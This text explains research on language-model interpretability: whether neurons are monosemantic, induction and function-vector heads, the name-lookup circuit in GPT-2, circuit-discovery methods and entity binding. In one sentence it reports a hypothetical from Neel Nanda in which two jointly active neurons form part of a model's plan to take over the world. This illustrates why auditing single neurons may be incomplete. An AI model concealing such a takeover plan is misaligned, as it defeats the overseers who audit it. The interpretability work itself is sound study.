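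The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November with more formal tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. The researchers first removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts at each step. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. A neuron's range looks widest among its weak activations, so this result gives some reason to concentrate on the strong ones.

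Tigges and colleagues then sorted each neuron's activations by mechanism instead of by topic. They traced which earlier components drove the neuron and which later components used its output, then grouped activations with similar circuits into *modes*. Most neurons had either one mode or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. In the paper, they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more careful position than the essay's title suggests.

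In a final set of tests, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model given only a description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, since a vague description of the right subject would often be enough. A harder test is to simulate the neuron's activations from its description. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and in the range where the neuron was strongly active, the simulated activations undid 73% of the damage that the researchers judged restorable. The agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

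### The objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay's standard for what counts as a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The objection has force because an auditor with enough freedom in choosing the description can find something in common among almost any set of inputs.

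Cammarata anticipates part of this in his essay. He doesn't think much depends on the exact percentage, and he would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. He thinks the important question is why those meanings share a neuron. This is a reasonable answer to disputes over thresholds, but someone could still invent the explanation after the fact. The tests in the companion paper guard against this better, because a description that predicts new activations can be shown to be wrong.

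Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. No description of either neuron alone would reveal the plan. Cammarata answers that explanations constrain one another, so each neuron becomes easier to interpret as researchers fill in its surroundings, and understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding one part of it. He calls the most ambitious version of this prediction highly speculative, and nobody has yet mapped a large language model in this way.

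Another objection concerns scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the companion paper's removal test to 23 open models to measure how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For Goodfire's own model, the share also depends on which neurons are counted and how they are ranked. The 7.8% of activations that Tigges and colleagues kept excludes an expert that is active on every token. Including that expert raises the share to about 18%, or to 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. Larger models may well have cleaner neurons, as Cammarata believes, and still require a researcher to read many more of them to explain one token.

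### Tracing circuits through neurons

A neuron that responds to several features can still be useful for tracing a mechanism if only a few neurons matter for the behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), months before Cammarata's essay. They ranked MLP neurons by *gradient-based attribution*, which in its simplest form multiplies a neuron's activation by the rate at which the output changes with it. An activation of 2 and a rate of 0.3 give an estimated contribution of 0.6. The method estimates every neuron's effect at once, without ablating neurons one at a time.

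Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons were as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Sparse autoencoders had seemed necessary because circuits made of raw neurons needed too many parts. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. On questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and steering those groups changed the answer. Working with neurons also avoids training a second network and any errors that network introduces.

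These results are compatible with superposition. A neuron could represent both agreement and something unrelated, and a test containing only agreement sentences would never reveal the unrelated feature. The results weaken a practical argument for sparse autoencoders more than they weaken the theory behind them.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closer to testing superposition itself, because it examines what a neuron writes as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description based on the activating text didn't mention John. A neuron writes the same output vector, up to strength and sign, whenever it is active, so one that packed two unrelated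 concepts together should tend to write traces of both. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against arbitrary packing, to the extent that their method of translating output vectors into words can detect it.

### What would decide between them

The clearest evidence for superposition would be a circuit that spreads a feature across neurons for other features and later recovers it, with ablation showing that a later neuron depends on the combination. *Zoom In* describes a car feature that appeared to spread across a set of dog neurons, and the researchers assumed that later neurons recombined the pieces to recover the car. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah, now reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination. He knows of no other published candidate.

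Another test is to retrain the network from different random starting points. If a network puts features on the same neuron only because they rarely occur together, many pairings are almost equally good, so different networks should often pair different things. A cat feature might share a neuron with cars in one network and with violins in the next. If one feature instead grew out of the other, the two should keep appearing near each other, even if the exact neurons differ. Copies of the network saved during training would also help, by showing whether a neuron's second meaning grew from the first in small steps or appeared separately. Auditors would have to judge whether features are related without knowing which pairs came from real neurons, since otherwise the dispute over loose descriptions would return.

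Both processes could also operate in the same network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a way to start measuring this, using features that a network learned from ordinary text rather than synthetic ones. The researchers took an MLP layer with 8,192 sparsely active neurons and trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it, with a normalized squared error of 0.078. Because they know the original neurons, they can check which ones each neuron in the smaller layer combines and whether those belong together. However, unlike Cammarata's smaller image networks, the compressed layer had no opportunity to develop coarser concepts of its own, because it learned only to copy the larger layer.

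## Induction heads: how a transformer continues a pattern it has seen once

Whether a neuron carries one feature or several matters less for a mechanism made mostly of attention heads. The best-known mechanism of this kind continues a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, the model gives B a higher probability. This works even for a surname that never occurred in training. Barez and colleagues use this mechanism as a case study in three chapters of their survey.

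In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found the mechanism in small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. It needs two heads, one in each layer. The first, a *previous-token head*, records in each token's residual stream which token came before it. The second, an *induction head*, uses that record to find where the current token appeared earlier, and copies the token that followed it.

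### Where to attend and what to copy

For a head at token *i*, which can attend to that token and all earlier ones, the share of attention that token *j* receives is

share(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ), where qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ and kⱼ = W_K xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the residual stream at token *i*. The vector qᵢ is the *query* and kⱼ is the *key*, and the share is large when the two match. (Models usually also divide each dot product by a constant.) The head then adds this to the residual stream at token *i*:

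output(i) = Σⱼ share(i, j) × W_O W_V xⱼ

The matrices W_Q and W_K affect only where the head attends, and W_V and W_O affect only what it copies. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit and the second pair the OV circuit. They also describe a way to study the copying alone, by running the model once, saving all the attention shares, and running it again with those shares fixed. In a transformer without MLP layers, the output scores are then a sum of contributions from the tokens, apart from a rescaling step.

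In one-layer transformers, this division causes recognisable mistakes. Suppose a head helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the scores of "mind" and "bay". But the head copies the same information from "keep" in both cases, so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors like this by reading the weights.

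### A surname, step by step

In the text "D urs ley said D urs", each word or fragment is one token. The model has just processed the second "urs" and has to predict the next token.

1. At every position, the previous-token head attends one token back and copies that token's identity into a separate part of the residual stream. The stream at "ley" now carries its own identity and a record that "urs" came before it.
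2. At the final "urs", the induction head computes its query from the current token. It computes its keys from the records, so the query for "urs" matches the key at "ley".
3. The induction head's OV circuit reads the identity of "ley" and adds a vector that raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

The table shows the second step, with an invented score of 5 for a match and 0 otherwise.

| Token | Recorded previous token | Match with "urs" | Share of attention |
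|---|---|---|---|
| D | none | 0 | under 1% |
| urs | D | 0 | under 1% |
| ley | urs | 5 | 97% |
| said | ley | 0 | under 1% |
| D | said | 0 | under 1% |
| urs | D | 0 | under 1% |

One layer is not enough, because a head in the first layer computes each score only from the two tokens it compares and their positions. Its score for "ley" cannot depend on the "urs" that came before. In the two-layer model, the previous-token head generates the feature "preceded by urs", and the induction head uses it to generate the prediction. These steps are the same for every pair of tokens A and B.

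Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving the model the same sequence of random tokens three times in a row. The model couldn't rely on knowing which words usually go together, but the induction heads still attended to the right places.

Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. A positive eigenvalue of the matrix that runs from the attended token to the output scores means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores, which is roughly what copying requires. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, both for this matrix and for the one that matches the query to the recorded token. They don't treat this as proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own scores.

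### An abrupt improvement early in training

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to use earlier text to make better predictions without changing its weights. Induction heads clearly contribute to it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines whether they account for most of it, using 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters.

Reading the weights was impractical in the larger models, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. A head's *prefix-matching score* is the share of attention that a token in the repeat gives to the token after its earlier occurrence. In the invented table, that share is 97%. An induction head must also raise the probability of the token it attends to.

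This definition can cover different mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism that produces the same behaviour. In this one, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its *position*, and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. With a difference of 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on average, at the 500th position as at the 50th. The induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss, which otherwise fell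 smoothly, had a visible bump there. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no bump and never gained much from context.

Changes in individual predictions fit the mechanism too. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model became much better at completing later occurrences of "The Dursleys". It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

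Several things might still have changed at once during training, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each key is an adjustable mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's:

new kⱼ = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

Each head has its own *s*, a number between 0 and 1 learned during training. Smeared keys give a single head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. One-layer models with smeared keys did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they did without them.

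Ablation gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads even *increased* the measured amount, probably because damage to ordinary prediction left more for context to improve. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
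|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and from the known mechanism |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also suggested that in large models, other mechanisms that combine heads might form during the same period of training and instead account for much of the in-context learning. Their measure could hardly have shown such a difference between small and large models, because it gave about the same result for a tiny two-layer model and for the model with 13 billion parameters. Larger models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins.

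### What has to go right during training

The abruptness is puzzling because training changes the weights in small steps. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied it in two-layer transformers without MLP layers. Each training example contained two images with arbitrary labels, followed by a third image from one of the same two classes, and the network had to give the matching label. For a while, the network guessed between the two labels and was right half the time. Then its accuracy jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

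Singh and colleagues developed a technique called *clamping*, in which they hold chosen activations at the values a finished mechanism would produce, from the start of training. If the network still goes through a sudden change, the parts it has left to learn must depend on one another. They identified three such parts:

- attending to the previous token and copying it forward
- matching the current token against that record
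- copying the attended label to the output

Earlier work focused on attention and matching, and often assumed that copying was easy to learn. When Singh and colleagues supplied everything except copying, the network learned copying smoothly, without a plateau. When they supplied the whole first layer and nothing else, the plateau and jump remained, but the change took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

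A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose the mechanism works only as well as their product. Training reduces ½(1 − abc)², so it pushes *a* upwards at a rate of

bc × (1 − abc)

If all three strengths start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If *b* and *c* are already 1, it is 0.9, or about 90 times faster. Progress is slow at first because each part is nearly useless without the others, but as each part improves, the others improve faster.

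This account also explains why the jump came later when the task had more image classes or more labels. The network learned the match more slowly with more classes and the copy more slowly with more labels. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger token vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, though they tested only the small image task.

The networks were also highly redundant. One of the eight second-layer heads could reach 98% accuracy alone, but the other seven could also reach about 98% without it. As with backup heads, ablating that head alone would understate its importance.

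### Copying words instead of tokens

Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their largest model that copied random tokens and also helped with translation or matching abstract patterns. They proposed that induction heads in large models match and copy meanings as well as tokens. Translating is harder than copying one token at a time, because a word may be four tokens in one language and two in another.

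In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used activation patching on words such as "waxwing", which has the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head's output makes "ax" more likely before "w" has appeared, the head probably carries the whole word and not only its next token. The heads that did this were mostly different from the heads that copied random tokens. The word-copying heads also tended to attend to the end of the coming word, where models often store the meaning of a multi-token word, while the token-copying heads attended to the next token.

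Feucht and colleagues then ablated each group separately. Without the word-copying heads, which they call *concept induction heads*, Llama-2-7b became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without the token-copying heads, it could not copy nonsense but could still do the other tasks. It could copy lists of English words after either ablation, because either group is enough for that.

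When the researchers removed 32 token-copying heads and asked for exact copies, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a shorter equivalent expression. The separation between token-copying and word-copying heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, and a few heads in Llama-2-7b seemed to copy either the next token or the next word. Still, the results favor a version of Olsson and colleagues' proposal in which related heads share the work over one in which the same heads do all of it.

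### Copying a role

Some patterns repeat with different tokens and meanings each time. In "lamp river lamp, coin moss coin, tile fern", the next word should be "tile", because the first and third words of each group are the same. An ordinary induction head doesn't help here, since "fern" hasn't occurred before.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this rule, ABA, and the related rule ABB in Llama3-70B. The model chose the right token 95% of the time after two examples made of random tokens. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of head act in turn:

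- *Symbol abstraction heads* attend from the third word of each example to the matching earlier word, and record that word's place in the group without its identity.
- *Symbolic induction heads* copy this role from the examples to the end of the text.
- *Retrieval heads* attend to the word with that role in the unfinished group, and copy it.

Their patching experiment tests whether certain heads carry a word's role in the pattern or the word itself. They compare the text above with "river lamp lamp, moss coin coin, fern tile", which follows ABB. The correct answer to both is "tile". If the heads carry the role, copying their activations from the ABB run into the ABA run should produce "fern", the second word of the unfinished group in the ABA text. Copying the answer itself could not produce "fern", because it is not the answer in either run. Heads in early and middle layers had the predicted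 effect.

This extends induction from tokens to roles. Yang and colleagues found that the symbolic induction heads were distinct from the ordinary ones, and they interpret the mechanism as a form of symbol processing. So far, the evidence for that broader claim comes from only two very simple rules in one model.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) gives partial evidence that symbolic mechanisms are general across networks. Transformers trained from scratch on a rule task also developed symbol abstraction heads and reproduced some of the signatures found in pretrained models. In these transformers, the heads inferred the rule and a rotation mechanism then applied it to the new case, so the later steps may differ between networks.

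### Heads that carry the task

In *few-shot learning*, a model performs a task on a new case after seeing several worked examples in its prompt, such as words paired with their opposites. Many researchers had credited this ability to induction heads. A competing explanation is that certain heads produce a *function vector*, a compact representation of the task. Adding that vector to the model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

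Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function-vector heads* in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled examples and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

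The strongest induction heads and the strongest function-vector heads overlapped little or not at all, but heads that scored highly on one measure also tended to score fairly highly on the other. This correlation could confound an ablation study, so Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while leaving the strongest function-vector heads in place, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy substantially, while removing induction heads hurt it no more than removing random heads did.

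This doesn't refute Olsson and colleagues' ablations, which used a different measure of in-context learning. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. The mistake was to treat the two measures of in-context learning as interchangeable. Model size also matters, because the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model. A mechanism can therefore recur in larger models but matter much less for a particular ability.

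Function-vector heads may develop from induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000, about when Trott found previous-token heads emerging, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They suspect that learning induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. That would not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. They also consider that the heads may never have switched, and that a single head may do both jobs while its attention spreads out. A direct test would be to prevent induction heads from forming during training and see whether function-vector heads still appear.

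### Recall as a test of other architectures

Repeating random tokens tests a model's recall separately from its knowledge of language. The test requires only the model's predictions, so researchers can use it on architectures that have no attention heads to inspect. Such a test can also guide design. In the smeared-key experiment, researchers traced a missing ability in one-layer transformers to keys that carried no information about the previous token, and supplied that information with a small change to the architecture.

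Memory is the obvious limit for architectures that compress everything they have processed into a fixed-size state. A transformer's memory grows with the text, because it keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. Repeating 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 requires storing 16,000 bits, because a random sequence can't be compressed. Lengthening the sequence until accuracy falls shows how much a model with a fixed-size state can recall exactly. Average loss on ordinary text could hide this limit, since grammar and general knowledge make many words predictable without copying.

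## Who did what: mechanisms that look up names, objects and list items

"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". An induction head alone would not help, because the word that followed "John" last time was "and". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out most of how GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 attention heads) gets the right name. They call the task *indirect object identification*.

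Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's output score was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Producing the right name is harder than choosing it over one wrong name, and its average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model in its own run.

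A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out this rule, and they sort those 26 into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "and" that "John" came just before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "and", which signals that "John" is a repeat and where it occurred |
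| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and send the same signal |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | At "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly copy names when the regular name movers are missing |

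Three of these heads, one duplicate-token head and two induction heads, fit their group only loosely. The negative name movers are odd because they make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the penalty for the model's mistakes by making it less confident.

### Path patching

Ablating a head changes everything that later heads compute from its output, but to draw a circuit, a researcher needs to know which later components the head acts through. In an invented network, head A outputs *a*, head B outputs 3*a*, and the final score is 2*a* plus B's output. Changing *a* from 1 to 0 lowers the score by 5, of which 2 comes directly from A and 3 comes through B.

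*Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced, measures one such route at a time:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again. Hold every attention head at its original output except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name version. Let the MLP layers recompute.
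3. Save what the receiver (for example, the query of a later head) would get in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, give the receiver the saved value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the score difference between the two names.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They patched each head's direct route to the output, which substantially lowered the score difference for three heads, the name movers. These heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers passed the residual stream at each name through a head's copying weights (its OV circuit) and looked for the same name among the five highest-scoring output tokens. The name appeared there more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

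The name movers would copy "John" just as readily, so something has to direct their attention to "Mary". Patching the paths into the name movers' queries revealed the S-inhibition heads, and patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed the duplicate-token and induction heads.

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the place where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by building sentences in which one was reversed or random while the other stayed the same, then patching in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences. The resulting score difference was roughly

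2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where each signal is 1 if intact and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 if random. The position therefore mattered more than twice as much as the name. It seems to be a relative position, because lengthening the text before the sentence hardly changed the result. The heads were passing along a *pointer*, meaning the location of a piece of information instead of the information itself. The induction heads help to supply this pointer, a different job from predicting the next token, and Wang and colleagues didn't establish how they do it.

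### Three tests, and what the circuit failed

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. F(M) is the average score difference for the full model. F(C) is the average score difference when only circuit C works normally and every other head outputs its average activation on three-name sentences.

In the paper's narrower sense, *faithfulness* requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap between them was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. But a cruder circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, had a gap of only 0.1, so a circuit can evidently match the model's performance without including all the heads involved.

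*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this quantity should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This test is necessary because of the backup heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5%. They suspect this backup behavior results from dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

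The 26-head circuit behaved much like the full model when random sets of heads or whole groups were removed from both. But a search for the most damaging sets, adding one head at a time, found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference. Removing the same heads can therefore affect the two very differently. The most damaging sets usually mixed heads from several groups, and nobody has a good explanation for them.

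*Minimality* requires every head to matter in some cases. Each head passed, but some had an effect of only about 1% of the original score difference.

These numbers don't measure what the MLP layers contribute, because the researchers left those layers intact in all the tests. Removing a single MLP layer usually did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task. The circuit explains how heads route the names, but not what the MLP layers between them do.

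Still, the rule correctly predicts a mistake. If the model discards names that occur twice, repeating "Mary" should make it wrongly favour "John" more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again, such as one about her having a good day, just before John hands over the milk. The model then favoured "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% in the original sentences. Adding a sentence about John reduced the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the mistakes. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

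### Automating the search

Finding the circuit by hand took a great deal of patching. Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers on that project, then helped to automate the patching step. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call their algorithm ACDC. It treats the model as a graph in which heads and MLP layers are nodes and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. Starting at the output and moving backwards, ACDC tests each edge as follows:

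1. Replace the activation on the edge with its value from an altered prompt.
2. Measure how much further the predictions move from the full model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
3. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

A coarse run of ACDC on the names task took eight minutes on one NVIDIA A100 processor, but runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. The detailed graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,900 edges, and ACDC has to test each one separately. On another task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five component types in the known circuit.

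On the names task, it kept nine heads, all of them among the 26, but missed the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, it kept 443 edges and found them, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not described. These extra heads might be false positives, or the original circuit might have been incomplete, as the completeness test suggests. Agreement with the manually identified circuit is therefore an unreliable standard.

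Redundancy is also a problem for ACDC, because if either of two edges is enough, it removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues saw the order of testing affect the result in one experiment, and they warn that the choice of measure and altered prompts can matter a lot.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with an estimate for every edge at once:

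estimated change = (altered activation − original activation) · rate at which the measure changes with the activation

Each pair of prompts requires two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, which computes all the rates. The researcher then ranks the edges by score and keeps the highest. Arora and colleagues later used the same kind of gradient-based attribution on neurons instead of edges.

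The estimate assumes the measure changes at a constant rate between the original activation and the altered one. Suppose the measure equals the square of an activation *e*, and patching changes *e* from 1 to 0. The true change is −1, but the rate at *e* = 1 is 2, so the estimate is −2. Syed and colleagues found errors of this kind in a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects.

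Despite those figures, the ranking recovered the known circuits better overall than ACDC did across three tasks, although ACDC did better on one of them. Syed and colleagues recommend using the estimate to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Hanna and colleagues with another improvement, which is to integrate the rate from the original activation to the altered one. In the invented example, the average rate between 1 and 0 is 1, which gives the exact answer.

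None of this shows what the surviving components do. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies the same task in an architecture without attention heads, calls this the major downside of the automated methods. AI agents might supply the interpretations, but the names circuit is now a poor test of them because models can recall it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 outlines the circuit and names its main groups of heads. The answer contains two errors. It credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, and it describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering the score of "John" directly, although they do so by changing where the name mover heads attend.

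### The same heads in another task

If every task had its own circuit, a complete collection of circuits would be about as hard to understand as the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether tasks have separate circuits in GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family. They first found the names circuit there too, except that its negative name mover attended only to the second mention of the subject and lowered that name's score, which helped the model answer correctly.

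They then looked at a task with colours. After one solved example, the model reads that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on the table, and has to give the colour of the pencil. Path patching showed three stages:

- Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" in the question repeats an earlier word.
- *Content-gatherer heads* bring information about the question to the final token.
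- Mover heads, mostly the same ones that copy names, attend to the colours and copy one.

Of the 32 most important heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover appeared only in the names circuit, and the three content gatherers only in the colours circuit. In both tasks, a repeated word determines what the mover heads copy, but the signal marks what to ignore in the names task and what to look for in the colours task. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap, but point out that the circuit for later years in GPT-2 small shares essentially nothing with that model's names circuit, so a large overlap isn't inevitable.

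GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but only 49.6% of its answers were right. When the researchers stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what random guessing would give. Blocking randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

The inhibition heads were also active in the colours task, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of singling out the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make the circuit behave as it does with names, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads responded as expected from the names circuit. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap in heads, because two tasks could use the same heads in different ways. However, the researchers chose tasks they expected to need similar steps, so the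 78% overlap doesn't show how much two arbitrary tasks would share.

### Labels that tie an object to its owner

A model can't answer every question about who did what by discarding repeated names. In "Mary has the key and John has the coin", it has to keep track of who has which object, a problem called *binding*.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model attaches the same abstract label to both members of a person-object pair. "Mary" and "key" both get label 0, and "John" and "coin" both get label 1. The activations at "key" encode the object together with its label. To answer a question about Mary, the model finds her label and retrieves the object with the same label.

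Swapping activations tests whether a model looks up objects by where they are stored. If an experimenter swaps the positions of the activations for "coin" and "key", such a model would assign the objects to the wrong people. Feng and Steinhardt found that the original pairs stayed together, which makes sense if each label moves with its object.

A binding label is an unusual feature because it doesn't correspond to anything in the world. Label 1 can mark John's things in one text and a country's capital in the next. This is useful because the same heads can match labels whatever the text is about.

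### One story through the lookback

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, followed labels of this kind all the way to an answer. They wrote simple stories with two characters, two containers and two drinks, along these lines:

Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer. Then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. What does Carla believe the cup contains?

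The labels record the order of appearance. Bob is character 1 and Carla is character 2, the bottle and cup are objects 1 and 2, and beer and coffee are drinks 1 and 2. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the answer then takes shape in four steps:

1. The model copies the labels of the character and object to the drink. The residual stream at "coffee" now holds an *address* (character 2, object 2) and, with it, a *payload* (drink 2).
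2. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies their labels to the final token as a *pointer* (character 2, object 2).
3. Attention matches the pointer to the address at "coffee" and brings back the payload. The final token now holds the label "drink 2", but not yet the word.
4. "Drink 2" serves as a new pointer. It matches the same label at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word "coffee".

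Prakash and colleagues call each match a *lookback*. It resembles induction, but an induction head needs only one record of the earlier token, stored at the token after it. In a lookback, the model copies a label to two places so that one copy, the pointer, can later find the other, the address. This suits a model that reads a story before the question, because it can store addresses beside any information it might need and build the pointer once the question arrives.

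The best test is of step 4. The researchers wrote an altered story in which Carla comes first and the drinks are new, so the answer is "tea", the *first* drink. They then copied the residual stream at the final token from the altered run into the original one. The answer should change from "coffee" to "tea" if the copied stream held the word itself. If it held only the label "drink 1", the answer should become "beer", which is the first drink in the original story and the wrong answer in both. Copying at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer" and copying after layer 56 produced "tea", so the second lookback happens between layers 52 and 56.

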